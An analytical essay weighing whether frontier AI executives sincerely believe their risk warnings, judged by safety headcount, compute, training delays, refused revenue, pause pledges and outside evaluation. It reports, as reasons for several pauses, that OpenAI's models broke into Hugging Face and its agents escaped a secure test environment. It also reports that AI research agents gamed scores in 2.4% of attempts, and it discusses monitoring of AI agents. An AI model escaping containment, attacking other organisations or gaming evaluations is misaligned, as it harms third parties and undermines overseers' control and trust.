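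Most AI executives would deny that someone who believes the warnings has to stop building AI. If Ford stops making a truck, that truck can't catch fire, but if Anthropic stops, another company's AI could still cause the disaster. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 25% with their company at the front and 30% without it. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would tell them to continue, but would tell them to stop if Anthropic's presence sped up the race and raised the chance from 20% to 25%. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help endanger billions of people would tell them to stop in both cases. Newport's claim that "every reasonable ethical system" demands stopping is therefore too strong. His suspicion is still reasonable, because an executive with shares in the company has an obvious motive for preferring the estimate in which its presence lowers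 the risk.

Newport rejects the argument from competition. He told an interviewer in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that no accepted principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country is selling it too. He also points out that when American biotech companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits and didn't rush to clone humans before China could. Their example shows that an industry can ask for restraint without racing first. But forgoing human cloning presumably lost those companies little revenue, and a rival that went ahead would hardly have gained a lasting lead.

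Executives have more trouble answering the other half of the demand. A company that felt unable to stop alone could still put all its resources into getting every company to stop. Anthropic has spent money on politics, but the draft bill it showed to Congress fell far short of making every company stop.

The weakest premise is that people who believe the warnings would do what morality requires. In a comment on Newport's blog post *Dear AI Companies*, a reader objected that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the grave risks of their business and carried on. Another replied that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. That difference is real, and the AI companies' warnings could still be marketing, but the fossil fuel example shows that people can know their product is dangerous and keep selling it.

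Newport has moved towards thinking that the companies mean their warnings. In the June interview he said that calculation explained the warnings less well than Silicon Valley's culture, where such talk is normal and for many people "quasi-religious". He did see signs of calculation in how Altman and Amodei softened their predictions about lost jobs when Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares. But in September he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that conversations with people connected to the companies had increasingly persuaded him that "their commitment to futurist ideas" drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. His complaint is that those ideas are wrong and the people who hold them reckless.

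### Why a believer might employ few safety staff

Competition is a poor excuse for a tiny safety team, even if it may excuse building AI. At the costs worked out earlier, 300 safety staff take up 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, so hiring them would hardly make it lose to its competitors. A leader who feared catastrophe and felt unable to stop building AI would have even more reason to hire them.

A safety team may be small because qualified people are scarce, but a rich company willing to train people could probably have hired dozens more. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 600 people reached a late stage of selection for the empirical part of its summer 2026 fellowship in AI safety research. MATS has about 120 places in each intake, so at least 480 of them did not get one. Many of those may not have been good enough for a frontier developer, and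 beginners need experienced supervisors, who are harder to find.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that AI companies guard their strategies but publish their vacancies. Outsiders can therefore partly check whether a safety team is small because the company can't find candidates. A company that wants safety researchers and can't find them should have job postings that stay open for months. If it has no such postings, a shortage of candidates is unlikely to be the reason.

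More staff might also achieve little if a safety team mainly lacks ideas or computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked chips more than staff. An executive could sensibly stop hiring in that situation, but one who feared catastrophe would presumably provide the chips. Ideas are harder to supply, and an executive who thought nobody had good ones could be terrified and still employ very few people.

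Some companies may spread safety work among engineers who have other duties. A company can easily claim to do this, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The claim is more believable if the company can name someone with the time to look for dangers and the power to stop a launch.

Anthropic's founding theory was that it is better to have a careful developer at the front than none. That explains why someone who believes the warnings would build AI, but it makes a small safety team harder to explain, because the theory justifies such a company only if it is more careful than its rivals.

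The remaining explanation is that executives are inconsistent. People who believe smoking will kill them still smoke, and an executive can believe in a distant catastrophe while spending every working day on this quarter's product. Such inconsistency would not excuse the executive, but it would mean the warnings were sincere.

### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, and his company, xAI, has had one of the smallest reported safety teams. He has publicly warned that AI is an existential threat since 2014 (Fortune, 2025). In August 2017 he wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Fortune, 2023). Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he argued that AI could end up "killing us all" if people seeking a profit had any control over it. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios'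 *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

In the February 2026 Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build a cyberweapon. The xAI headcount comes from two unnamed sources and doesn't include everyone who worked on product safety or the model's behaviour. Olson gave the same number for xAI in March, but may have been repeating the Post's figure.

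Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions, but Musk has given an explanation elsewhere, after staff departures left xAI without its former safety team. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, summarises Musk as claiming that safety teams are powerless and fake and exist only to reassure outsiders, while at xAI safety is everyone's job. Musk added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either.

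The first part of his reply resembles the argument against treating headcount as a signal, since companies do have reasons to keep a safety team for show. The rest is weaker. If safety was everyone's job at xAI, it was done badly. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact about Grok. X and xAI released picture-editing tools despite internal warnings, and over 11 days in December and January Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The comparison with Tesla is also weak, because a carmaker can learn from crashes and improve the next model, while an AI catastrophe might not leave anyone a chance to try again.

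Former employees describe the company more harshly. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit against xAI that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Disappointed employees may exaggerate, but some of the company's conduct is public. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. Soon afterwards it published a risk framework that set a 50% limit on a measure of how often a model was dishonest. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI announced a week later, scored 71.9%. xAI argued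 that this wasn't a serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) promises to address malicious use and loss of control, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also covers loss of control. But xAI wrote the 2025 framework to comply with California law and based parts of the 2026 framework on a European code of practice, so they are weak evidence of what Musk believes.

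A shortage of talent or computing power doesn't explain the small team. xAI recruited researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and had hundreds of "AI tutors" labelling Grok's answers. It also began advertising for safety staff after the pictures caused a scandal, although one post dealt with abuse, spam and child safety. The company has enough data centres to rent some to Anthropic.

Three other explanations fit better, and Musk could be sincere under all of them. Fortune (2023) reported that at xAI's launch he said he wanted "to build a good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe. Someone who thinks the right purpose will make an AI safe has little need for safety researchers, at least to prevent loss of control. The second explanation comes from OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who implied in court that Musk's concerns sharpened whenever somebody else was in charge. A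 man who mainly fears other people's AI would warn loudly and hire few people to restrain his own. The third comes from Mowshowitz, who thinks Musk is not very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that is right, he could believe in the danger but lack the motive to do much about it.

Musk was also warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI, so he can't have started in order to promote the company. Suppose this makes an observer 80% confident that he is sincere. If 10% of believers and 40% of non-believers would run a company with such a small safety team, as in the original example, learning about the team would lower that confidence to 50%. If 30% of believers would do so, it would fall only to 75%. The team's size is much better evidence that safety was a low priority at xAI than that Musk sees no danger.

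### When AI does the safety research

AI agents can already do some of the work of safety researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, test it for about half an hour on one chip, look at the score and try again.

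The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure. Together they covered seven of the ten, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

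The costs matter most for headcount. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for two days cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $1.5m assumed earlier for one safety employee would keep about 43 agents running day and night for a year. A company could therefore cut its safety staff and still do far more of this kind of research.

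In a further test, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten failures. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

A benchmark or an automated audit could measure all these failures. Much research on catastrophic risk has no such score, so somebody has to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make that judgment. Experienced researchers rated proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear and confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.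 Most models did little better than chance, though the test is small enough that each score could be off by about 10 percentage points.

Agents can also make mistakes that nobody catches. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk that would remain even if no agent cheated. On questions where people can't easily tell good work from bad, the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

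An executive who feared catastrophe would still want experts to choose the projects and check the results, but might need fewer people to run experiments if AI agents could run them. A company with 50 excellent reviewers and thousands of agents could be doing more for safety than one with 300 staff and no agents.

Counting AI agents as safety staff would make headcount even weaker evidence of what executives believe. A company could run 1,000 agents around the clock for a year at $4 an hour each, or $35m in total, which is less than the cost of 24 human researchers. An executive who thought the danger was nonsense could easily afford that for the sake of an impressive announcement.

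## Which sacrifices are harder to fake than headcount?

A safety team is weak evidence that executives believe their own warnings, partly because it is cheap. Three hundred people would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, and the company could move them all to product work within weeks. In 2026 the leading developers also gave up things they value more than payroll, including training time, a government customer and some control over what outsiders learn about them.

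### Four tests

Four questions help to judge how much any such sacrifice reveals:

- What does it cost a non-believer, after subtracting whatever it earns or saves?
- Would a believer find it cheaper?
- Can outsiders check that the company really made it?
- How easily can the company reverse it?

The questions about cost test whether a sacrifice is a costly signal, meaning that it is worthwhile for believers but not for non-believers. It also matters whether the sacrifice can be checked or reversed, because a company can get credit for one it announces but never makes. OpenAI apparently did this when it promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment.

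Suppose 50% of believers and 10% of non-believers would make a given sacrifice. If believers lead half of 100 companies, 25 believers and five non-believers would make it. Seeing a company make the sacrifice can therefore raise an observer's confidence that its leaders are sincere from 50% to 83% (25 of 30). The likelihood ratio is 5, compared with 1.5 for the safety team in the earlier example. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at 56%.

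The sacrifice in this example is good evidence even though half of believers wouldn't make it, because so few non-believers would. If 30% of non-believers would make it too, the observer's confidence would rise only to 63%.

When few leaders would make a sacrifice, whether or not they believe their own warnings, its absence reveals little. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complains that Amodei is very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Postponing a sale that raised $81.3bn would have been strong evidence of belief. But if only 10% of believers and 2% of non-believers would have done it, going ahead should lower an observer's confidence that Amodei is a believer only from 50% to 48%. A believer who wants to stay ahead of less careful rivals needs the money too.

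### Compute

An AI company reveals more by giving up computing power than by paying salaries, because a chip running a safety experiment can't also train a stronger model or serve a customer. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%.

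Anthropic spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to research, which is only a guess, safety's 6% share would be worth about $300m a quarter, or $1.2bn a year. That is more than two and a half times the cost of 300 safety staff.

Depending on what Anthropic counts as safety, this compute could include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring the company's own agents, and studying deception in small models. A company that doubted the risk of catastrophe would still want refusals and monitoring. If those made up two-thirds of the total, only 2% of research compute would be left for work that is harder to explain commercially.

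After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that the system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, according to 刘's (2026) report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. That is expensive, but a company whose agents have just attacked another business would want such monitoring whether or not its leaders feared extinction.

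One week is also a very small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week and all other research uses 94. If a training run that used 40 of those 94 units ends, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without anyone doing more safety research. Anthropic picked the week, did the counting and published the result two months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

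A company can change how it divides its compute from one day to the next without outsiders noticing, so compute is even easier to take back than staff. Anthropic has discussed reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A published minimum share of compute for safety work, maintained all year and with records checked by independent evaluators, would be much harder to fake than a one-time figure. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements like these.

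### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

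Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can presumably use better methods than one that started in November. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

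Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead over its rivals while barely changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous AI. Sincerity should be judged by the loss to Anthropic, which is hard to estimate. If the new model would add 10% to revenue of $68bn a year, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $785m in sales. If further research recovers all but two and a half days of the delay, the cost falls to about $47m. Anthropic could also use the chips set aside for the run to serve customers instead of leaving them idle.

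The announcement included another sacrifice that may well be bigger. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that those moved earlier will stay in their new jobs indefinitely. Anthropic's revenue averages $6.6m per employee, so 100 people account for $660m a year, and engineers who train frontier models are probably worth more than the average. Transfers are still headcount, but unlike new hires, they take people away from the work that keeps Anthropic ahead. The transfers to security are weaker evidence that executives believe their own risk warnings, because a company that feared only theft would also want more security engineers.

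### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic had promised. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

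The wait may still matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

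Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. An executive who believed their own warnings might reasonably refuse to wait that long unless rivals had to as well, because those rivals could use their own new models at once. An executive who didn't believe them but wanted credit for caution would also choose a short wait and call for a long one that Congress may never pass. The difference between the 14 days Anthropic accepted and the 60 it recommended is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei believes. We will learn more from whether the company keeps to the 14 days when a competitor is about to overtake it.

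### Did the delay cost Anthropic anything?

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added about $190bn to the company's market value, bringing it to $1.42tn, according to 정's South Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026).

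Much of the rise had other causes. The shares had fallen below their $83 sale price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. Other technology companies rose too, with Alphabet up 7.4%, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But if investors' approval of the delay accounted for even 1% of the rise, it was worth $1.9bn to shareholders, more than twice the higher estimate of the lost sales. Amodei couldn't have counted on that reaction, so the delay may have looked costly when he chose it, but the next company to announce a delay will have his as a precedent.

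Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have finished training some models and be spending the time on later stages of their development, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is a reasonable point about an outright lie, but few employees would risk their jobs to reveal that a schedule was going to slip by three weeks anyway.

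### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and tests suggesting that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety.

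The two-week pause probably cost OpenAI little. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7bn, or about $27bn a year. If the pause delayed a model worth 10% of that revenue by two weeks, it cost about $100m. OpenAI's operating losses, at $12.3bn a quarter, were more than that every day. The suspended run could have cost much more, because OpenAI set no date for resuming it. Investors were also already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, and a company in that position has more to lose from slowing down than the leader does.

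Both of OpenAI's reasons would also have persuaded someone who didn't believe the warnings. Another escape would have invited lawsuits and an angry Congress, whatever Altman thought about extinction. 刘 reports that some Chinese internet users wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since nobody outside could tell the difference.

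Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a more powerful model. In September its agents escaped from a secure test environment again, and it paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictable delays would also be better evidence that executives believe their own warnings, because a company that stops only after an accident may just be limiting the damage.

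### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive refusal concerned the use of its models rather than their training. It would not let the US military use them for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

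Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company thinks the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends.

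This sacrifice does well on most of the tests. Outsiders can read the government's orders and the rulings, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word. Giving in now would not recover the business already lost. Anthropic may not have foreseen how harshly the government would respond, in which case its first refusal is weaker evidence than the eventual losses suggest. But it was still fighting in court eight months later, when it knew the consequences.

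The refusal mostly shows that Anthropic's leaders will sacrifice a lot for a principle. That makes it more plausible that they would do the same for safety, but it doesn't show what they think the danger is. An executive who finds mass surveillance repugnant but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would lose no more by refusing than a believer would. The objection to autonomous weapons is a little more relevant, since someone who expects to lose control of AI has an extra reason not to arm it. The principle was also fairly narrow. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic for other "questionable military engagements".

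A better example of refused revenue would involve a product that the leaders consider dangerous. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It loses sales every week that it withholds a model it has already paid to train. The pause still has a commercial explanation, because a customer who used Claude for a major cyberattack could cost Anthropic far more than a few weeks' revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, "at many points". These sacrifices could be good evidence if Anthropic gave their dates and amounts.

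### Promises to pause

A company can promise in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic made such a promise in its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said the core of the pledge was that if the models' capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Some of the companies cited competition, making any pause depend on what their rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk,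 and that several of the reviewers are prominent people worried about such risk. This might have made their grades harsher, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

A sincere leader could have made the same change, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may do little for safety and lose its influence over what happens next. But competitors in this industry consistently press ahead, so a pledge that lapses when they do constrains a company very little.

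Even a firm pledge to pause would be a flawed signal, because leaders who doubt the danger would expect it to cost them less than leaders who believe in it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5bn. Leaders who think there is a 30% chance that their models will cross the threshold would expect the pledge to cost $1.5bn, while leaders who put the chance at 2% would expect it to cost $100m. The flaw would disappear if believers valued the pause itself enough to make up the difference, which they might if they thought it would prevent a catastrophe.

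A pledge is a fairer test if leaders who believe their own warnings and leaders who don't both expect to have to keep it. Anthropic's 14-day wait meets this condition because every new frontier model triggers it. A penalty for breaking the pledge, such as forfeiting a large deposit, would make it an even stronger test.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce the promise. The Index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and its reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes. In his latest pledge, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That pledge depends entirely on his own judgment, so no outsider could tell whether he had broken it.

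Within months of weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no promise required it to. A withdrawn pledge is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will ever slow down.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside access differs from the other sacrifices because the risk to a company depends on what it has to hide. Leaders who privately dismiss their own warnings, or ignore their safety team, risk an evaluator finding out. Sincere leaders with sloppy security also risk exposure, but what an evaluator finds is less likely to cast doubt on their sincerity.

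METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report shows the kind of criticism a company can expose itself to. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review came out at a bad time for Anthropic, six days before its share prospectus became public.

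Access still had limits. In a second project, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. A company would want to keep that information secret whether it feared an AI race or was protecting trade secrets, so the redactions don't favour either explanation.

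The terms of the project limited the damage from the redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust. If reviewers lacked those rights, a company could cut the worst parts of an outside review and use the rest as advertising.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders stationed inside the company. It plans to draw them from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams', so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as the compute split. They could answer several of the questions raised above, including whether Anthropic had really scheduled a training run for November.

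Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't impose any. This objection is strong if the aim is to make companies safe, but weaker if the aim is to learn whether leaders are sincere, because an evaluator who can publish doesn't need the power to fine anyone. The bigger difficulty is that evaluators examine systems and procedures, so they may discover that a company takes its precautions seriously without learning whether its chief executive does so out of fear or because customers expect it. Letting them watch executives decide whether to release a model would bring them closer to an answer.

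Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, but the evaluators would notice, and the public would probably assume they had found a problem.

### Can a rich company buy all of these?

Anthropic's wealth, including more than $130bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, doesn't by itself defeat the argument, because even a very rich non-believer loses by paying $1bn for a reputation worth $500m. But being believed is usually worth more to a more valuable company. At a market value of $1.42tn, a delay that cost Anthropic $785m would pay for itself if it raised the share price by 0.06%. By that standard, a non-believer could have afforded the six-week delay, and probably the transfer of 100 engineers as well.

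Several sacrifices at once don't necessarily solve the problem either. Two independent sacrifices, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise an observer's confidence that an executive believes his warnings from 50% to 96%. But Amodei announced the delay, the staff transfers and the 14-day wait in a single essay, while safety researchers were publicly turning against Anthropic. One decision to win them back could explain all three, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent sacrifices would be.

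The objection is weaker for sacrifices that money can't undo. A company can rent more chips and hire more people, but it can't buy back a lead it lost to a rival by delaying, or pay an honest evaluator to overlook what is in its records. These sacrifices are still easier for a company that is comfortably ahead, so the same delay would be stronger evidence from a developer in second place.

The table rates each kind of sacrifice as companies were making it in early December 2026.

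| Sacrifice | Net cost to a non-believer | Cheaper for a believer? | Can outsiders check it? | Easy to reverse? | Rating as evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Low, since much of the work pays for itself | Yes, if the leader thinks the research helps | Poorly, because companies don't publish counts | Yes, by moving staff | Weak: most large developers would hire a team anyway |
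| Compute | Moderate, as chips have other profitable uses | Yes, for research on catastrophic risk | Poorly, from one week that Anthropic chose | Yes, within a day | Weak: an audited yearly minimum would be much better |
| Delay | Perhaps $47m to $785m for Anthropic's six weeks | Yes, if the time reduces the danger | Partly, as the original schedule is private | Partly, since later research can catch up | Moderate: stronger when no accident forces it |
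| Refused revenue | High in the Pentagon dispute | Hardly, when the refusal concerns surveillance | Yes, through government orders and court rulings | Not fully, as lost business may not return | Weak: the dispute is strong evidence of principle but says little about extinction |
| Binding promises | Low while the danger seems remote | Often not, because believers expect to have to pause | The wording, but not always whether the company kept it | Yes, as four companies have shown | Weak: companies wrote the promises and then rewrote them |
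| Outside access | High if the company has insincerity to hide | Yes, because there is less to expose | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes, but people would notice | Moderate: potentially the strongest, if evaluators can see how leaders make decisions |
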